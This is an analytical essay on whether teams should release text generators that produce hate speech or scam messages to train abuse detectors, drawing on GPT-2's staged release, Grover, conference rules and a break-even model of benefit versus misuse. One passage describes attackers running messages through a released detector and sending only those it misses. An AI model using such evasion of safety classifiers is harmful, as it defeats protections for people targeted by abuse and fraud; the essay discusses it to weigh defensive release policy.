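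Publishing these details isn't necessarily careless, because reviewers need to know exactly what a model was asked, and readers need to see what the volunteers in an experiment heard. But in these cases restricting the files does much less than it appears to, because access to the paper is unrestricted. Anyone who assesses a project's safeguards has to read the appendices as well as the ethics statement.

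Authors could put the sensitive parts in a supplement for reviewers and approved researchers, and describe them in general terms in the paper. Readers could still follow the argument, but would need permission to repeat the experiment. This works only if the authors do it before they post the first version online, because other sites copy a paper within days and later edits don't reach the copies.

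### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt to control a text generator by limiting its release was OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which Wullach and colleagues later fine-tuned on hate speech. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version. It said it was withholding the full model partly because people might use it to mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

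OpenAI planned to use the delay to study the risks. It gave outside researchers early access, and one group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that fine-tuning could make the model write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also worked on software to recognise the model's output. When it released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That statement is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented misuse, or few people may have wanted to misuse a model that often wrote incoherent paragraphs. Nobody tested releasing the model all at once for comparison. The delay was also less complete than it looked, because in August two graduate students published their own version of the full model. They said anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000 in computing costs.

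Staged release therefore delayed misuse by at most nine months, and by only about six for anyone willing to use the students' copy. A six-month delay might be worthwhile for a new model that few others can build. Builders of augmentation generators have no such lead, because they usually start from a model that is already available, and a misuser can begin work on the same day they do.

### What conferences ask for

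Academic conferences could impose a common standard, since most researchers want to publish at them. Their rules ask for both caution and openness.

In 2025, USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, began to expect authors to share their data and code by default, or explain why they haven't. The conference also requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work, including harm that could follow from publishing it. PersonaHate's open science appendix lists the code and data that readers can download, and its ethics appendix explains the limits on them.

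Conferences on language processing take a similar approach. Many use a shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, in which authors fill in a checklist. They state whether they have discussed the risks of their work, what licence covers anything they release, and whether they have reported their experimental settings and the full instructions they gave to human participants. For a team that studies scam calls, reporting those instructions in full may mean publishing a scam script.

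Both sets of rules let authors withhold something dangerous if they give a reason. But a reviewer can easily see that the code is missing and mark the paper down, while the harm from releasing it is speculative and would happen to someone else after the conference. Authors who want to be safe with reviewers will therefore tend to share too much and add a paragraph about responsible use.

The rules also leave the details to each team, so six projects with similar aims ended up with six different arrangements. HateBench appeared at USENIX Security in 2025 without the code that Becker and colleagues needed. It might be more useful to have a rule that authors must name the particular misuser each restriction is meant to stop. They would find this hard to do for a dataset that anyone could regenerate in a week.

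### Has a gate ever stopped anyone?

No good evidence shows that an access restriction or a licence has prevented the misuse of an augmentation generator. A paper with a request form comes out before most people have applied, so it can't include data on how well the form worked. Measuring that would require a follow-up report on how many people applied, how many were refused, and whether any of the files turned up elsewhere.

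Most of the known attempts to restrict access have failed. Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan only after many people had downloaded it. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan. A single person with access can permanently defeat this kind of restriction by sharing the files.

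These cases give a biased picture, though, because leaks make the news but nobody records the people who give up when they see an access form. Both models were also famous, which made them more tempting to copy than a hate speech dataset in a research archive. Access controls on obscure datasets may work quite well, partly because so few people try to get past them.

The evidence on refusals is better because researchers can test them directly, by sending the same requests to different models and counting how many each refuses. No comparable test exists for release terms. Researchers could run one fairly easily by applying for gated datasets with weak or invented reasons and counting how many applications are approved. Because this would involve deceiving the people who review the applications, the study would first need approval from an ethics board.

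## Does the misuse risk outweigh the defensive value?

The misuse risk probably doesn't outweigh the defensive value of building an augmentation generator, but it can outweigh the value of releasing one. A team that keeps its generator private and shares only the finished detector gets most of the defensive benefit and gives harassers and fraudsters very little. Whether releasing the generator is justified depends on how much detectors improve, who adopts them, and how many harmful messages the release causes. Nobody has measured the number of messages, but we can work out how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit.

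### Building and releasing are separate decisions

If the gardening club builds a generator of gnome adverts, uses it to train its detector and then deletes it, the club has a better detector and the dishonest trader has gained nothing. Until then, the main risk is a leak. So before building the generator, the club should mostly ask whether it would beat cheaper methods, such as word edits or having a large model label real posts. If it wouldn't, even a small risk isn't worth taking.

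A team that has built a generator can release four different things.

| What the team releases | What defenders gain | What misusers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The detector | Better filtering at once, with nothing to train | A way to test messages before sending them |
| The generated texts | Material for training and checking their own detectors | Ready-made messages, mostly unsuited to a particular target |
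| The pipeline (code and prompts) | A way to cover new topics, groups and languages | Less trial and error |
| The fine-tuned model | More examples with little effort | A working generator that the team can't take back |

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that each kind of release helps different people. An expert can rebuild the code from the paper, so published code mostly helps people with less skill. Published model weights mostly help people who can't afford the training. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the work but not to do it themselves. Fine-tuning a generator costs very little, so a released model saves a misuser some time and lowers the skill needed, but it saves hardly any money.

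### Do attackers already have equal tools?

The most common argument for openness concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for assessing open-weight models around this idea. Applied to an augmentation generator, the argument goes like this:

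1. Only the harm that a release adds should count against it.
2. Harassers and fraudsters can already get equally good text from models they can download.
3. Therefore the release does little harm.

The first premise is reasonable, but it can mislead a whole field. If fifty teams each reason that their generator adds nothing to the other forty-nine, all fifty will publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Their objection doesn't apply to general-purpose models that anyone can already download, because those will stay available whatever the teams decide.

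The second premise is true of the ability to write abuse, but less clearly true of the convenience of doing so. Zhang and colleagues say PersonaHate didn't create that ability, because the models they used were already public, but they accept that packaging everything into a scalable pipeline may add some misuse.

Kapoor and colleagues' examples show how much convenience can matter. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but a fine-tuned model lets someone with no skill make them for any specific person. Hateful text seems closer to the software case, because writing an insult never took skill.

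The conclusion also needs evidence, and there isn't much. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies of misuse against six steps:

1. Identify the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what the open model adds.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The spear-phishing study covered neither existing defences nor the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that the studies don't show an increase in risk, not that the risk is low.

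They give email filters as an example of a phishing defence that works whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Chen and colleagues later tested phishing detectors and found that most did worse on machine-written email, which casts doubt on that claim.

### If attackers gain nothing, do defenders gain anything?

The argument about equal tools also applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe call knowledge that people would have obtained without the publication "counterfactual possession", and they consider it for both sides. A large platform can download the same models as a harasser and build its own generator. They think companies such as Facebook are the most likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves. If a team argues that its release is harmless because anyone could rebuild the generator, it can't consistently argue that the release is valuable because defenders couldn't.

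Both claims can be partly true if harassers and defenders need different things. A harasser needs only text, while someone training a detector also needs reliable labels, a sensible balance between groups, and evidence that the detector works on real posts. In PersonaHate, sorting hateful texts from harmless ones took about twice as much processor time as generating them with the downloadable models. Publishing the labels, the selection code and the trained detector therefore saves defenders a lot of work that a harasser would never have done. Publishing only the generator helps both sides produce text.

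The defenders who benefit most are probably small organisations that can run someone else's code but couldn't have designed the system. Some amateur harassers have about the same level of skill, so it's hard to help one group without helping the other.

### Do generators make the best detectors?

Grover is the best-known example of a generator that its builders released for defence. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained it to write fake news articles, including headlines and authors. They then trained different language models on 5,000 examples of both Grover's articles and real journalism, and tested how well each model could tell them apart. The best existing detectors were right 73% of the time, compared with 92% for a version of Grover. The researchers concluded that releasing generators was critical because defenders would otherwise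 have little protection against them.

Much of Grover's advantage came from its size. The version that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest rival had about 355 million. A Grover of roughly the rival's size scored 79.5% on articles from the largest generator, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2. Being related to the generator still helped, but by about nine points rather than nineteen.

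The experiment also shows that defenders don't always need the strongest generator. A detector trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover did little better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%. A team could therefore publish a weaker generator, keep the strongest one private, and still give defenders much of the benefit.

Zellers and colleagues did something like this. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers explained that they had published the smaller models and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied. He gave three reasons for releasing them:

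- Grover wasn't very dangerous, because its articles had flaws and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message.
- Copying it was easy, since the largest model cost only $35,000 to train.
- Researchers needed the models themselves to study attacks and defences.

The first reason no longer holds for a new generator, because current models write fluently and follow instructions. The second has become stronger, since many augmentation generators now need no training.

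Grover's detector also tested for machine authorship, which is a poor indicator of whether a message is abusive or fraudulent. Grover therefore doesn't show that a hate speech generator makes a good hate speech detector. Evidence for that claim comes from experiments such as PersonaHate, where the gains on human-written posts were often small.

Even releasing a detector carries some risk, because an attacker can run messages through it and send only the ones it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a test in which Grover's detector filtered Grover's own articles. The articles that survived were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Instead of releasing the detector, a team could run it as an online service and limit how many messages each user can check. But users would then have to send private messages to an outsider, a serious drawback for a phone company that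 wants to catch scam texts. Giving copies to vetted organisations would avoid both problems, though a copy could still leak.

### Why people are harder to fix than software

Computer security researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the software's maker before publishing. This works well because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to all users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed this tradition without checking whether their field resembles computer security.

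The argument for restraint assumes that publishing a threat helps defenders only if an affordable fix exists and people will adopt it. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. Companies can't easily stop employees from recognising their boss by voice, and wouldn't want to. Publishing a threat should therefore help defenders less in AI than in software.

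They compare this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system.

However, a detector is itself a kind of software fix. An email provider can install a better filter and protect all its users at once, even if none of them becomes harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe list this kind of central control among the factors that make a defence easier to spread. Their argument is therefore weak for openly hateful posts on a large platform, where a filter can provide most of the protection. It is much stronger for phone calls, private chats and polite emails about invoices, which a filter may never receive or may be unable to tell from honest ones.

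Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is also tentative. They think publication will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and they deliberately leave out the wider benefits of open science.

### Will defenders use it in time?

A published generator helps defenders only after someone uses it to improve a detector and deploys that detector, while a fraudster can use it immediately. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) discussed this race between attackers and defenders with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism, in five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025.

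The experts expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later. They described teams that were already overworked and adapting too slowly. One child safety specialist said the workload sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent in a year, while resources stayed about the same. Others complained that platforms, police, banks and phone companies share too little data and too few tools.

These are opinions, and the last workshop took place nearly two years ago. Google employs four of the five researchers and hosted the workshops. But people who do this work every day are in a good position to know how long their organisations take to adopt something new.

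Slow adoption makes the order of release important, because a team can publish more later but can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. More harmful messages get through while the team waits, but it can prevent much of that harm by releasing the detector immediately and deciding about the generator later.

It's less clear whether attackers or defenders will end up ahead in the long run. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2024) left the question open in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, their report on a 2023 expert workshop, and predicted several years of uncertainty.

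### Who favours what

Much of this disagreement dates from 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, opposed OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, at first arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, but argued that the danger made openness more important because researchers needed the tools to build defences. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who published a copy of GPT-2, objected to the length of the delay. He pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several.

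More recent positions are closer together. Kapoor and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and several universities, emphasise the benefits of open models but accept that some of these models add serious risk. Shevlane and Dafoe lean towards restraint but do not oppose publication in general. Zhang and colleagues released their code but not most of their texts, while Welsh and Edwards left it to the company running the model to control misuse.

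### How likely is misuse?

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest assessing the likelihood of misuse in three stages. Researchers first ask whether a system can perform a harmful task at all, then how well it performs it, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. The framework is for general-purpose AI systems, but the same questions apply to an augmentation generator.

A hate speech generator could clearly be misused, because it has to write hate speech to be useful for training detectors. It is much harder to tell whether misusers would choose it. They would do so only if it were better, cheaper, easier to use or more reliable than the alternatives, and researchers haven't compared research generators with ordinary downloadable models on these points.

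Such comparisons are possible for some kinds of misuse. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and others by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. The experiment shows how well a model can do the task, but measuring marginal risk would also require comparing one model with another.

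Nobody has publicly traced a case of abuse or fraud to a text generator built to train detectors, though such cases would be hard to trace. Researchers may also be looking for the wrong kind of misuse. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead came from criminals who used encryption to hide their activities.

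### A break-even calculation

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh benefits against risks. A simple model can do this, if only roughly. Suppose that, over some period:

- platforms that adopt the improved detector receive N harmful messages
- the improvement raises the share they catch by g
- the release causes M new harmful messages
- detectors catch a share r of the new messages

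The improvement stops gN messages that would otherwise have got through. Of the new messages, (1 − r)M get through. If every message does the same harm, the benefit and the harm cancel when gN = (1 − r)M, which gives:

M/N = g/(1 − r)

For example, suppose platforms receive 10,000 harmful messages and the release helps detectors catch another 2% of them, or 200 messages. If detectors catch 80% of the new harmful messages the release causes, 1,000 new messages would put 200 past the detectors and cancel the benefit. The release does more good than harm only if it adds fewer than 1,000 messages, or 10% of the original number.

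The table gives the break-even point as a percentage of N. In the last column, each new message does 4.5 times as much harm as an existing one, so the break-even point is 4.5 times lower.

| Extra share caught (g) | r = 50% | r = 80% | r = 80%, new messages 4.5 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 points | 4% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 15 points | 30% | 75% | 16.7% |

These inputs are all illustrative. The 4.5 is the ratio of the click rate for tailored emails to the click rate for adapted spam in Heiding's phishing trial. It is a pessimistic assumption, because a fraudster without this generator could use another model to tailor emails.

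Published gains in F1 can't simply replace g, because F1 also depends on precision. A detector with 80% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 68.6. If its precision rises to 65% and its recall stays the same, its F1 rises to 71.7, even though it catches no more messages than before.

The model also leaves out false alarms, which can matter more than misuse. If 1% of messages are abusive, training a detector on the generated text in Wullach and colleagues' first experiment would cause about 17 more false alarms for each additional abusive message caught. If wrongly blocking an honest message does at least about a seventeenth of the harm of letting an abusive one through, the false alarms cancel out the benefit even without any misuse.

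Both g and M should include only what the release itself causes. This excludes improvements from a detector that a platform would have built anyway and scams that a fraudster would have written with another model.

Timing also matters, because M starts to grow on the day of the release, while N starts to grow only when platforms adopt the detector. If adoption takes a year, a three-year calculation includes three years of misuse but only two years of better filtering. With a steady flow of messages, the release can then cause a third fewer new messages before it does net harm.

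### English hate speech with plenty of data

Detectors for English hate speech already have many real examples to learn from, so a gain (g) of 0.5 points is a reasonable guess. It matches Cardiff-RoBERTa's average F1 gain in PersonaHate, but none of that gain came from human-written posts, so g could be zero.

With a gain of 0.5 points and 80% of new messages caught, the release can cause new posts equal to 2.5% of N before it does net harm. If the platforms receive 100,000 hateful posts a day, that is 2,500 new ones a day. The downloadable models in PersonaHate could write that many in about an hour, so it wouldn't take much misuse to cancel the benefit. But a harasser could get the same text from the same models without the release, so the release may cause very few new posts.

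The estimates of misuse risk and defensive value are both too small and uncertain to show which is greater. Releasing the detector would provide whatever defensive improvement there is, so there's little reason to release a fine-tuned generator as well. Publishing the code may still be worthwhile so that others can check the research.

Some groups have few examples even when the total is large, though. In HateXplain, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples, and the ten least common for only 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the performance of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on machine-written texts varied widely by group, with an F1 of 92.8 for texts about Christians but 63.5 for texts about straight people. Generated examples could improve abuse detection for a neglected group much more than the average suggests, and a team could share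 those examples with platforms without publishing the generator.

### A new type of scam with few examples

A generator helps most when a scam is new and defenders have only a few dozen examples. An optimistic gain in that case is 15 points, somewhat more than the 11 points of F1 that Welsh and Edwards found for fake hotel reviews. With so few real examples to train on, the detector is assumed to catch only half of the new messages. The release then breaks even when the new messages reach 30% of N, or 6.7% if they are 4.5 times as harmful.

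Those limits are low for a new scam, because platforms have received few of its messages. If they have received 10,000, the limit is 3,000 new ones, or about 670 under the harsher assumption. The invoice fraud that Microsoft detected in August 2026 involved more than a million emails in three days. The harm from a single imitator on that scale would be hundreds of times the benefit, even if the detector caught half the emails.

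The original scammers don't need the generator because they already have the messages. It would be more useful to other criminals who have heard of the scam but haven't seen enough examples to copy it, so publishing early could help the scam spread.

A team in this position should probably build the generator quickly and keep it private. The team can give the detector or the generated texts directly to large email providers and phone companies, which could protect many people without a public release. Smaller providers could get the detector a little later. Once the scam is widespread, publishing the pipeline would add much less risk because imitators can already find plenty of real examples.

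### A language with poor coverage

The hardest case is a language in which detectors work badly and platforms employ few moderators. Kelley and colleagues' experts pointed out that attackers can now write in languages they don't speak, while moderators are often unavailable in many languages. They hoped AI could help fill that gap. None of the experiments described so far measured how much an augmentation generator improves detection in such a language, and PersonaHate covers only English.

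We have no measured value for g, so we try several. If detectors catch only 30% of the new messages, a gain of 10 points breaks even when the number of new messages is about 14% of N, and a gain of 2 points when it is about 3%. If the new messages are 4.5 times as harmful, these break-even points fall to about 3% and 0.6%.

A larger gain may also come with more misuse, because both depend on how well the model writes the language. A model that writes well enough to produce good training examples can also produce convincing scams, and a fraudster can use it as easily as a researcher can. The automated judges may be worse at labelling these texts than English ones, so the project would need fluent speakers to check the labels.

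Adoption matters more than the size of the gain. If no platform runs the improved detector in that language, N is zero, and even one harmful message that gets through makes the release a net loss. Before publishing a generator, a team should find a platform or phone company that will use the detector, and test it there on real messages. Until then, the team could share the texts and the detector with local researchers and moderators, who are also the most likely to notice when the labels are wrong.
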